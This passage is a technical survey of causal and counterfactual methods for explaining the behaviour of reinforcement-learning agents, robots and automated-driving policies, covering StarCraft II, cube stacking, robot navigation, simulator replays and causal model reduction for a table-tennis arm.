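Madumal and colleagues also recruited 120 people online, divided them into four equal groups, and showed them all clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group received no explanations, and another received explanations from an older method, which names the variables that an action is likely to increase. The other two groups received answers from the action influence model, one in the form described above and the other in a more detailed form that split actions into smaller steps.

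After five clips with explanations, each person watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16. Madumal and colleagues found that people given the ordinary causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, compared with 8.97 for the older method and 8.53 for no explanations. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.006). The detailed version averaged 10.20, which did not differ significantly from any of the other scores.

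People rated the causal explanations higher than the older kind for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent may simply not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player.

A gain of about two points is useful, but it isn't evidence that the explanations were faithful. A well-trained agent mostly takes actions that are good for it, so people who know which actions are good can predict it fairly well. The same knowledge would mislead them when the agent makes a mistake, which is often when an explanation matters most.

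For the follow-up, 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of their own. *Distal Explanations* says in its introduction that these referred "predominantly" to a future action that depended on the current one. For example, one person wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Such explanations were common, but references to time came third in the counts, behind mentions of the agent's actions and of features such as supply depots.

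Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. To produce these explanations, the group trained another network to predict which later action the current one makes possible. Suppose the agent trains soldiers and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The original program's explanation is that training gives the agent more soldiers, so it can destroy more of the enemy. The new program adds that the agent has fewer than 18 soldiers, the best number, and that training more will enable it to attack.

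The group compared the two kinds of explanation in a study with 90 people, each of whom saw three scenarios. In all three, people answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with none. The new explanations were significantly better than the original ones only when the person and the agent had to build something together. In that task, people chose their own next step correctly 81 per cent of the time with the new explanations, compared with 50 per cent with the original ones and 46 per cent with none. Presumably they knew what to get ready because they knew the agent's next move. The original explanations were not significantly better than none in this task or in a rescue mission, so the benefit found in the study of 120 people may not extend far beyond that game.

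### Why the cube fell

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) aims to explain failures instead of choices. A robot arm holds a 5-centimetre cube above another cube and lets go. Because its sensors and motors are slightly inaccurate, it may release the cube too high or too far to one side, and the cube may end up on the table.

They simulated 20,000 of these drops. For each one, a program randomly set how far off-centre the upper cube was in each horizontal direction (up to 3 centimetres), how far it fell (0.4 to 10 centimetres) and each cube's colour. The program then recorded whether the upper cube stayed on.

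From these records, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro built a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. An algorithm found the arrows by testing which variables were statistically independent. The two horizontal offsets and the height affected the outcome, but the colours did not. Since the program had set the offsets and the height at random, no hidden factor could have influenced both them and the outcome, so the arrows represent causes rather than correlations. To keep the table small, the researchers divided each offset into five ranges and the height into seven, which gives 175 combinations, each with its own probability of success.

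When an attempt fails, the program looks for the nearest combination of variable ranges with a predicted success rate above 80 per cent. Starting from the failed attempt's combination, it tries moving one variable into a neighbouring range, then tries combinations two moves away, then three, until it finds one that passes. The explanation is the difference between the failed attempt's combination and the one it finds.

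Suppose the robot releases the cube 1.5 centimetres to one side and 5 centimetres up. The model gives this a 58 per cent chance of success. Lowering the release to the next range, between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, raises the chance to 91 per cent, so the program outputs "The upper cube was stacked too high." Moving the cube one range closer to the centre would also have been enough. The program reports only the height because it tried that change first. The behaviour-tree search described earlier would have returned both answers.

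This attempt had a 58 per cent chance of success, so something the model leaves out, such as a slight tilt of the cube, presumably caused the failure. The Bayesian network gives only success rates for attempts in general, so it can't hold that factor fixed to answer a counterfactual about this attempt. In their review of causal explanation in robots, Marfil and colleagues place the method on the level of interventions, not counterfactuals.

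Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then compared the model, without retraining it, with two physical robots. A TIAGo with a two-fingered gripper and a UR3 arm with a suction gripper each made 180 attempts, five from each of 36 positions. The match between predicted and actual success rates was 71 per cent for the TIAGo and 69 per cent for the UR3. The second task was dropping a tennis ball into a bowl, a glass or a plate. They simulated 800,000 drops for this task, and the match with the physical TIAGo was 72 per cent. These figures measure how close the predicted success rates were to the actual ones. The experiments did not test how many explanations were correct.

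The mismatch was largest for higher drops. On the real robots, success began to decline at about 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than in the simulator. In the example above, "too high" may still be the right diagnosis, but the suggested range of 3.2 to 4.5 centimetres could also be too high for a real cube. With the tennis ball, the model overestimated success most for the plate, possibly because the real plate wasn't perfectly flat. One of the program's sample explanations is that a plate was too small, but on the real robot a flatter plate of the same size might have been enough.

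None of this explains why the robot released the cube where it did. In the simulation, a random number generator chose the position, so the graph has no arrows leading to it. On a real robot, the position depends on the sensors, the motors and the controller. Suppose the controller were a network that released red cubes farther to the left than blue ones. The graph would still correctly show that colour has no direct effect on whether a cube stays put, and the program would explain each failure by the cube's position without mentioning colour.

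One advantage of ignoring the controller is that the method works the same way for a hand-written program and a trained network. Someone who only wants the next cube to stay on may not need to know more, but an engineer who wants the robot to stop choosing bad positions needs to.

### What a small graph leaves out

A small graph is easy to read because it omits most of the world, but the policy may be responding to something the graph omits. A graph for the driving network that relied on a dashboard light might include pedestrians and braking but not the light. A reader using equations fitted to the human driver's recordings would then wrongly conclude that pedestrians caused the network to brake.

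Researchers have made more progress on learning the arrows than on choosing the variables. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the need to draw the graph by hand as the main shortcoming of distal explanations. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed that need by learning the graph from the agent's experience. *CausalXRL* (2026) presents a method for learning a graph for an agent that is already trained. It predicted behaviour well in four standard tasks, but graphs with hundreds of variables remain difficult to learn and display. Someone normally still has to supply meaningful variables, although *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a method by Kekić and colleagues that learns a small set of summary variables instead.

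*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) extends the graph so that explanations can cite the rewards in an agent's decision problem as well as facts about its surroundings. Covering both helps when nobody knows beforehand which kind of cause will matter. Users strongly preferred these explanations to the alternatives. But for a trained walking policy, citing the reward would explain how it was trained, not why it takes its next step.

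The simulator can introduce errors of its own. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the sim-to-real gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator reproduces badly. It warns that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting these inaccuracies. Suppose a policy learns to take long strides because simulated feet never slip. A causal model learned in the same simulator would show that long strides make the robot faster. Both the policy and the explanation would fail on a wet floor, and comparing them in the simulator would not reveal the problem.

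### Causal graphs on mobile robots

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, adapted the cube-stacking method to a robot that guides a person through a virtual warehouse. Their model predicts whether the person will consider the robot competent. If it predicts that they won't, a program searches for the smallest change in the robot's movement that should improve the rating. The method could explain a poor rating by showing, for instance, that the robot was turning away from its destination.

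The data consisted of 2,964 ratings from 60 people, which was too few to learn a reliable graph, so the researchers specified the arrows themselves. They also removed the map and the other pedestrians to keep the model simple. In an online study, the suggested movements raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behaviour by 83 per cent.

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) used a reduced version of this model on a physical TIAGo in a laboratory and the surrounding corridors, again without retraining. They labelled 57 short stretches of its driving as competent or not, and the model's classifications agreed closely with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

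They then let the model adjust the robot's speed and turning whenever predicted competence was low. This improved how the robot drove around obstacles. At corners, it spent less time standing still but took less direct paths, and in straight corridors it did slightly worse than the standard software. The model also sometimes moved the robot towards a wall. Its graph has no variable for walls or other obstacles, so an explanation from the graph couldn't have mentioned the wall.

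Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, learned the graph's arrows as well as its numbers. They simulated an hour of driving at a conference poster session and another hour at a buffet. The resulting graph shows that the time and place affect how crowded a spot is, that crowds and unexpected obstacles slow the robot down, and that its speed affects how fast the battery drains.

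The graph lets the program distinguish seeing a speed from setting it. A robot that someone observes at full speed has probably met few obstacles, and obstacles also drain the battery. Let S be the speed, L the battery loss and O the presence of an obstacle. To predict the loss at a speed that the robot chooses, the program calculates

P(L | do(S)) = Σ P(L | S, O) P(O)

where the sum is over the possible values of O. A prediction from observation alone would use P(O | S) in place of P(O), and so would assume too few obstacles at high speed. In simulated tests, the causal prediction was more accurate at every obstacle rate from 10 to 50 per cent.

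Castri and colleagues moved the model to a real building by keeping the arrows and re-estimating only the probabilities. This took two minutes of observation each for the poster session and the buffet, which 20 volunteers acted out. They estimate that relearning the whole model would have taken about two hours of recording. They assume that the same things affect one another in the simulator and in the building, and accept that this could fail if, for example, people deliberately blocked the robot.

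On a physical TIAGo robot, an ordinary shortest-path planner got stuck in the crowds after reaching 3 of 9 waypoints at the poster session and 2 of 6 at the buffet. The causal planner chose longer routes and reached all 10 waypoints at the poster session and all 9 at the buffet. There were very few runs, and Castri and colleagues leave larger trials to future work.

Their planner scores each stretch of a route by adding its length, 10 times the expected crowding and 5 times the expected battery loss. So the robot could truthfully report that it took a longer route because it expected a crowd in the corridor. That would be a discrete reason even if the corridor turned out to be empty, because the planner used the expectation to choose the route.

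The robot can cite this reason only because the graph is part of its controller. Liang and colleagues' robot also combines a causal model with conventional navigation software, and neither robot drives with a network trained in simulation. If such a network were in control, the same graph could still predict that the corridor would be crowded. But to find out whether the robot avoided the corridor because of the crowd, someone would have to remove the crowd and see whether the robot took a different route.

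## Explaining by re-running the simulation with one thing changed: automated driving

Engineers can remove a crowd from a simulated corridor much more easily than from a real one. If they have a copy of the policy, they can restore the simulation to just before the robot acted, change one thing, run it forward again and compare the outcomes. They don't need a causal graph or any knowledge of the network's inner workings, because the policy itself produces the new behaviour. Much of the research on this kind of replay concerns automated driving, where people often want to know which other vehicle changed the outcome.

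In an invented example, a simulated car comes up behind a slow truck and moves into the left lane, and a passenger asks why. Engineers restore the scene as it was five seconds earlier and run it 100 times. The runs differ because the other drivers, and perhaps the car's own policy, act partly at random. The car changes lane in 90 of the runs. The engineers then delete the truck and run the scene another 100 times, and the car changes lane in 15. The truck raises the frequency of lane changes by 75 percentage points, so it is a good causal explanation of the move.

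This test shows that the truck mattered, but not whether its slowness did. To find out, the engineers could keep the truck and raise its speed to match the car's. They also have to decide how far back to start the re-run. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) replay a neural driving policy's failures to train it further. They point out that a change made after the decisive moment can't alter the outcome, while one made long before it no longer isolates the decision. They also restore each vehicle's memory, because their policy's commands depend on what it sensed earlier.

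### A language model that questions the simulator

A busy junction offers many things to change. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose. Their program, AXIS, gives it four kinds of query:

| Query | What the simulator does |
| --- | --- |
| add | Puts in a new vehicle with a given start and destination |
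| remove | Runs the scene without a given vehicle |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

When a user asks about a vehicle's behaviour, AXIS turns the recorded motion into text and passes it to the language model with the question. The language model picks a query and the simulator runs it. AXIS then describes the new motion in words, along with scores for things such as collisions, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. This repeats until the language model signals that it has enough information, which took about five rounds on average, up to a limit of ten. The language model then writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

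In one example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. A lookup shows that vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane at the time. With vehicle 1 removed, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. If vehicle 0 has to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, its scores for safety and efficiency drop. The final explanation is that vehicle 1 blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. The language model also concludes that vehicle 2 had no influence, but only because a lookup showed it giving way, and it doesn't test this by removing vehicle 2.

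Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios had ordinary driving, two had a driver behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. For comparison, they also gave each language model the same description of the scene but no simulator. In a scenario like the one above, GPT-4.1's explanation for the lane change without the simulator was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, which is nearly the opposite of what happened.

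No people took part in the scoring. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one written by experts and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's destination and next action. The table shows each score without the simulator and then with it:

| Language model | Correctness | Destination predicted (%) | Next action predicted (%) |
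| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

With no explanation at all, the judge predicted 56 per cent of destinations and 53 per cent of next actions.

Correctness rose for all five language models, but the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers counted only the round whose explanation the judge had rated highest, whereas the language model without a simulator had one attempt. A passenger's car would have no judge to choose the best round. The percentages also suggest only about 22 questions per language model, so GPT-4.1's gain of 14 points amounts to three more correct predictions. The judge's ratings for qualities such as completeness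 and trustworthiness improved clearly only for DeepSeek-V3, and fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama.

AXIS did worst when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was out of sight. The language models' queries seemed to be based on the assumption that everyone drives sensibly, and none called for a simulation in which somebody didn't. All five models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which might produce better queries. But AXIS also runs only one simulation per query, a weakness that a better language model wouldn't remove. In the invented example, 15 per cent of runs without the truck would still show a lane change, and if AXIS's single run were one of them, the truck would seem not to matter.

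### Looking for patterns across many runs

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier program by largely the same group, CEMA, which avoids this problem by running 100 simulations for each question. CEMA rolls the scene back and randomly varies the other vehicles' destinations and paths. The car performs the action in question in some runs but not in others. To find the action's purpose, CEMA compares average travel times, accelerations and collisions between the two sets of runs. To find outside causes, it fits a statistical model that predicts the action from features of the other vehicles, such as whether one brakes, and ranks the features by their weights.

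If a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA gives the explanation "It will decrease the time to goal." If the passenger then asks why, it gives the reason that vehicle 1 will be slower. Its answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four test scenarios, and it still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic to 20 vehicles. Participants in a 200-person study rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people. They also reported slightly more trust in automated vehicles after reading explanations. But they only watched animations of the scenes, so they couldn't judge whether the explanations were faithful.

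CEMA ranks outside causes using correlation, which can mislead even in a simulator. One feature it uses is whether another vehicle is slower than the car, measured partly during and after the lane change. A car that pulls out to overtake speeds up, which makes the other vehicle comparatively slow. So part of the correlation may come from the lane change's effect on the car's own speed. AXIS can avoid this problem by removing the other vehicle.

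The answers about purpose are faithful for a different reason. The cars in these experiments use planning programs, not neural networks. Before choosing a manoeuvre, CEMA's car simulates possible futures and scores them on travel time, collisions and other factors. Travel time is therefore a discrete reason that the planner used. If a trained network were driving, the same simulations could show that changing lanes saves time, but that would be a benefit of the action, not the network's reason for it.

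### When nobody can run the driver

Engineers can't re-run a human driver, or a car whose software belongs to another company. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) instead build a model of the driver from recordings of traffic on German roads. Suppose a driver slowed down as another car overtook. Their program simulates other things the driver could have done and measures how far each outcome is from what actually happened. An outcome at distance d gets a target score of e^(−d), so the real outcome would score 1 and very different ones close to 0. The program then fits weights to a few features, including lane changes, speed, the gap to the car in front and collisions, so that their weighted sum approximates these scores. The weights are the driver's "reward profile" for that one decision.

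A planner using this profile chooses an action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a simulated version where the other car didn't overtake. If the two choices differ by more than a set threshold, the program reports that the overtaking caused the driver's action. It can add a motive from the profile, for example that the driver was prioritizing safety.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 motorway scenes. They assumed that two cars close together in one lane influenced each other and that the other cars in the scene were independent. With a threshold above zero, the method found at most 83.5 per cent of the assumed influences. One version of their earlier method, which doesn't use rewards, did better overall. In a separate scene where a lane branched, the method found an interaction between two drivers that was probably real, but it relied on unrealistic behaviour: the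 simulated car veered off the road both with and without the other driver's action.

The motives are harder to trust than the causal links, because many different goals could lead to the same choice and the program works from only one choice. Engineers explaining a trained policy don't need a stand-in for it, because they can run the policy itself.

### Removing objects from a neural driver's input

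In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) applied this method to PlanT 2.0, a network trained to imitate a rule-based driver in simulation. It takes in a list of nearby objects, the road layout and the route, and outputs a planned speed and path. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

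They set the thresholds this high because the network's plan also depends on the order in which objects are listed. Shuffling the list changed the planned speed or path by more than the thresholds about one time in a hundred. This order can therefore be a cause of what the car does, but a passenger would not accept it as a reason.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the removals to check a more convenient method, which is to read the attention weights in networks like PlanT. These numbers set how strongly each input feeds into the rest of the calculation, and engineers often take a large weight as a sign that an object influenced the car. The weights were a fairly good guide on straight, single-lane roads. On multi-lane roads and at junctions, they were more often small for objects that mattered or large for objects that didn't. These tests compare plans at a single moment and don't let the car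 drive on, so they can't show what would have happened several seconds later.

Other researchers edit camera images instead of lists. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tests driving policies on real images by changing either a pedestrian, who should affect the plan, or the lighting, which shouldn't. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object mentioned in a driving model's written reasoning.

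### Why frequencies don't settle a single case

The passenger in the invented example asked about one lane change, not lane changes in general. The frequencies of 90 and 15 per cent don't settle whether the car would have changed lane this time without the truck.

Imagine 100 sets of circumstances, each possible with or without the truck. The car changes lane in 90 of them if the truck is there and in 15 if it isn't. All 15 might be among the 90, in which case the truck made the difference to 75 of the 90 lane changes. At the other extreme, the 15 might include all 10 cases in which the car stays in lane if the truck is there. Then only 5 would be among the 90, and the truck would have made the difference to 85 of them. So the probability that the truck made the difference this time is between 83 and 94 per cent, and further independent runs can't narrow the range.

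In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the general point with a simpler example. Let U be a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. In one causal model, two actions both lead to the result U, so switching between them never changes the result. In another, one action leads to U and the other to −U, so switching reverses its sign. Since U and −U occur with the same frequencies, no experiment limited to one action at a time can distinguish the two models.

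A simulator can explain a decision better if it stores its random numbers. Wei and colleagues draw a number between 0 and 1 for each vehicle at each step and reuse those numbers in the changed runs. Suppose the policy in the invented example changes lane when the number is below 0.9 if the truck is there, and below 0.15 if it isn't. If the stored number is 0.5, the car changed lane because of the truck, but if it is 0.1, the car would have changed lane anyway.

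This answer depends on the rule that turns random numbers into actions. If, without the truck, the policy changed lane whenever the number was *above* 0.85, the frequencies would be the same, but a stored 0.1 would mean that the truck made the difference. For a simulated car, engineers can look up the rule in the program. They could also record the random numbers that a real car's policy uses. But they can't record the chance events that led another driver to brake, so the simulator's rule for those events is only an assumption.

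### Bounds that hold for every causal model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate what can still be said when nobody knows the rule. Let p be the probability of what happened, here a lane change with the truck, and q the probability of a lane change without it. If the two situations can't lead to the same states, as is the case here because only one of them contains a truck, the probability that the car would have changed lane anyway lies between

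max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.15, that is between 5.6 and 16.7 per cent, which matches the count of 5 to 15 out of 90.

They also allow for p and q usually being estimates. After 100 runs of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 82 to 95 per cent for p and 9 to 24 per cent for q. The range then widens to 0 to 29 per cent. More runs would narrow it towards 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but no further.

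If the two situations can lead to some of the same states, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore add assumptions, for instance that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual.

Their program uses the bounds to find the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to do well enough on average, even under the least favourable causal model. In one small grid world, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out in most cases, but it would have needed two changes to reach the goal in over 60 per cent of cases.

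A common alternative, the Gumbel-max method, picks one causal model. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020), which sets out the method, acknowledges that other models can fit the same observations and give different counterfactuals. Lally and colleagues found that Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions had to change. On a task about crossing a frozen lake, Gumbel-max policies averaged −4.8 points in the worst case, while theirs averaged 34.6. But their method needs a limited number of separate states, so engineers would have to divide the continuous positions and speeds of real traffic into ranges before using it.

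### When the simulator is wrong

Replays show what happens in the simulator, so explanations based on them can be wrong about real roads, just as the cube-stacking robots' explanations could suggest release heights that were safe only in simulation. A sensible first step is to re-run a recorded incident with nothing changed. If the simulated car doesn't do what the real car did, the changed runs have no valid baseline. Even if it does, the simulator might still be wrong about how other drivers would behave without the truck, and there is no recording to check that against.

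Some researchers hope to replace hand-built simulators with world models, networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two that generate video. In one case, a red car emerges from a side street, and the models must predict what the camera would have recorded if the car carrying it had accelerated. The red car should still emerge, but the models receive only the camera car's new path and the video from before the red car appeared, so they tend to generate a convincing video without the red car.

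To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built 186 cases in a conventional simulator, which could rerun the same scene with the new path. They scored each generated video from 0 (it resembled a scene in which the event never happened) to 1 (it matched the true counterfactual). The two world models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Zhang and colleagues then took the later part of the recording, shifted its pixels to where the camera would have been, and had the world models fill in the gaps. This raised the averages to between 0.64 and 0.70. But the videos cover only one second, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. Explaining a lane change would usually require a longer replay in which other drivers can react.

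Yang and colleagues propose a world model for robot arms that is meant to preserve the circumstances of the original event. Suppose a robot pushes a red block into a blue one. The model would infer the blocks' masses, the friction and any chance disturbance from how the blocks moved. It would then keep these fixed while predicting what would have happened if the robot had grasped the red block instead. It would also generate a new causal graph automatically for each action, so the arrow from the red block to the blue one could disappear when the robot grasps instead of pushing.

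Yang and colleagues have only proposed this method so far, describing experiments that would test it but reporting no results. They prove that recordings of what robots did can't determine what another action would have done in the same circumstances. They therefore assume that the same inferred circumstances apply whichever action the robot takes. During training, the model would predict the result of a different action, infer the circumstances from that prediction, and then have to recover what really happened. But both causal models in their example with U would pass this check, so it can't show which is right. Where a simulator can run two actions from the same state with the same random numbers, they suggest optionally training on such pairs as well, but the world model could then also learn the simulator's errors.

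## Finding the main cause of success or failure: a table-tennis robot

An engineer who trains a robot arm to play table tennis will want to know why it misses balls. Replaying one miss in the simulator with one thing changed, as in the lane-change example, could help explain that miss, but the next might have a different cause. To improve the robot, she needs to know what usually separates good episodes from bad ones. She can find out by changing the robot's actions at random over a very large number of episodes and having an algorithm summarise which changes raised or lowered the reward.

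### Replacing single decisions

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues adapted a technique that programmers use to locate bugs. They ran a trained policy many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaced its action with a default, usually a repeat of the previous action. A run passed if it earned more than a set reward and failed otherwise. For each state, the program counted the passes and failures among runs that used the policy's action there, and among runs that used the default. The highest-ranked states were those where using the default was associated with failure.

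To test the ranking, they built simplified policies that used the network only in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. In grid mazes, pole balancing and Atari games, these policies often did about as well as the originals, or slightly worse, while using the default in 90 per cent of states. In pole balancing, the decisions that mattered came when the pole was close to falling, though it spent most of its time near the centre.

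Counts of passes and failures measure correlation. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) instead uses the causal effect of the policy's chosen action at one step. This is the expected reward if the policy takes that action, minus the expected reward if it takes a random action at that step and then carries on as usual. In twenty mazes with lava, the causal ranking did about as well as the older ranking based on counts. Both methods suit agents that choose from a short list of actions, and the paper leaves continuous control, which most robots need, to future work.

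### Nudging every action

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random amount to every action instead of replacing a few. Their main example is a simulated table-tennis arm with four joints and eight air muscles, which contract when the pressure inside them rises. At each step, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds, the muscle pressures, and the ball's position and velocity. It outputs a change in each muscle's desired pressure.

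The robot receives a reward only at the end of an episode. If the racket hits the ball, the reward is 1 − (d/3)^(3/4), with a minimum of −0.2, where d is the distance in metres between the landing point and a target on the far side of the table. A ball that lands a metre from the target gives a reward of 0.56. If the racket misses, the reward is minus the smallest distance in metres between racket and ball, so a miss by 20 centimetres gives a reward of −0.2.

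At each step of the experiment, the program adds a random shift, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, to the policy's action A and sends the sum to the simulated muscles. The policy then observes the result and responds as usual. If the program instead fixed every action at a chosen value, the policy would have no influence on the episode. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) make a related argument in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, which presents an earlier version of the method limited to linear maps. They argue that fixing a variable cuts it off from its causes, so when a program intervenes on many variables at once, some interventions hide the effects of others.

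Kekić and colleagues set the size of the shifts at the point where larger ones began to lower the average reward noticeably, so that the shifts would have a measurable effect but leave the policy's behaviour mostly intact. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a method for scoring the importance of a policy's inputs, warns that too small a change can make an input look irrelevant when it isn't. Scores from changes of different sizes also can't be compared meaningfully.

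For the arm, the program drew 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. These ten million episodes took about 3,400 hours of processor-core time.

### Compressing an episode into one cause

Each episode contains several thousand numbers, because every state variable and action has a value at each of up to 150 steps. Kekić and colleagues treat these numbers as variables in a structural causal model, in which states affect actions, actions affect later states, and both affect rewards. The simulator already produces the effects of each shift, so unlike the group that explained the StarCraft II agent, they don't have to draw a graph of meaningful variables by hand.

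They then look for a much smaller model that responds to interventions in the same way, a procedure called causal model reduction. It has only two variables, a target Y, which is the total reward, and a single cause Z, connected by a linear equation with noise. The program has to learn a *state map*, which calculates Z from the states and actions in an episode, and an *intervention map*, which calculates how far a set of shifts moves Z.

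For example, suppose an episode has only two actions, the first doesn't affect the second, and the total reward is

Y = 2A₁ + 0.5A₂ + noise

The natural state map is Z = 2A₁ + 0.5A₂. The intervention map is 2i₁ + 0.5i₂, the change in Z when the program shifts the actions by i₁ and i₂. Adding 0.1 to both actions therefore raises both Z and the reward by 0.25.

These maps satisfy interventional consistency, which means that shifting the actions and then compressing the episodes gives the same distribution of Z and Y as compressing the original episodes and then shifting Z. Here both procedures add 0.25. No intervention map can make the simpler summary Z = A₁, with Y = 2Z + noise, consistent. Adding 0.1 to the second action raises the reward by 0.05, so Z would have to rise by 0.025 to account for it, but A₁ hasn't changed.

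A real policy reacts to the results of its earlier actions. Suppose it partly corrects the first action, so that A₂ = −2A₁ + noise. The state map stays the same, but a push of i₁ on the first action also lowers the second action by 2i₁, which reduces the reward by i₁. The intervention map becomes i₁ + 0.5i₂, so a push on the first action raises the reward half as much as before. The state map therefore shows which state and action values go with a high reward. Finding where a push would help, once the policy has reacted to it, requires the intervention map.

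Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve tested the linear version on a system where the right answer was already known from physics. They simulated four unequal masses joined by springs, gave them random pushes, and had the program look for two causes of the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The program found the system's horizontal and vertical motion. It also weighted the pushes on each mass in proportion to that mass, as mechanics predicts.

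### Fitting and reading the maps

An exact match between the two procedures is usually out of reach, so training makes the average mismatch as small as possible. For each set of shifts, the program measures how far the compressed simulation results differ from the small model's predictions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. To keep the calculation simple, it treats both distributions as normal. For a single variable with means μ₁ (simulated) and μ₂ (predicted) and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the divergence is then

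½[ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) − 1 + σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₂ − μ₁)²/σ₂²]

If the small model predicts no change in reward when the true change is 0.05, and both standard deviations are 0.1, the mismatch is 0.125.

This shortcut compares only averages and spreads, so a flexible state map can satisfy it with values of Z that cluster around several peaks, which would make Z hard to interpret. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a normality term. To compute it, the program rescales Z to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measures the area between its cumulative distribution curve and that of a standard normal distribution. In tests on artificial data, this term helped most when the shifts were small compared with the noise, and made little difference otherwise.

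If the maps themselves were large neural networks, they would need explaining too. For the robot tasks, Kekić and colleagues built them from Gaussian bumps, which are bell-shaped curves spread evenly over the range of each variable. At a given time step, a variable with the value x contributes

Σ wₖ exp(−(x − μₖ)² / 2σ²)

to Z, where μₖ is the centre of each bump, σ is its width and wₖ is a learned weight. Z is the sum of these contributions over all variables and time steps. The researchers can then draw a heat map for each variable, with time along the bottom, the variable's value up the side, and colour for the contribution. A linear map could show only that a larger joint angle at a certain moment is better or worse, whereas the bumps can show that a middling angle is best.

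But adding up separate contributions leaves out effects that depend on a combination of factors. Whether a high racket helps depends on the height of the ball, yet the map gives each racket position the same score at a given step wherever the ball is. The map can show that high positions do better on average, but not that the racket was too high for a particular ball.

### When only one explanation fits

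Flexible maps also raise the possibility that many different explanations fit equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exactly consistent explanation is unique, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, if the detailed model meets these conditions:

- Each state and action is a function of its causes, plus noise and any shift.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and its distribution has a Fourier transform that is never zero. Normal noise qualifies.
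- Rewards don't affect states or actions.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- Consistency holds for every possible shift of every state and action.

The proof treats noise as a kind of blur. If two state maps give the same average reward for every shift, their blurred versions are identical everywhere. The condition on the Fourier transform ensures that the blur destroys no detail, so the original maps must also be identical.

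Unlike this theorem, a second one guarantees that an exact explanation exists. It applies to models with normally distributed noise in which the states and actions may affect one another in complicated ways but the target responds linearly to their noise and shifts. Kekić and colleagues randomly generated ten such models, each with nine causes and one target, and the program converged on the known answers. But it used large neural networks for these maps and ten million sets of shifts per model.

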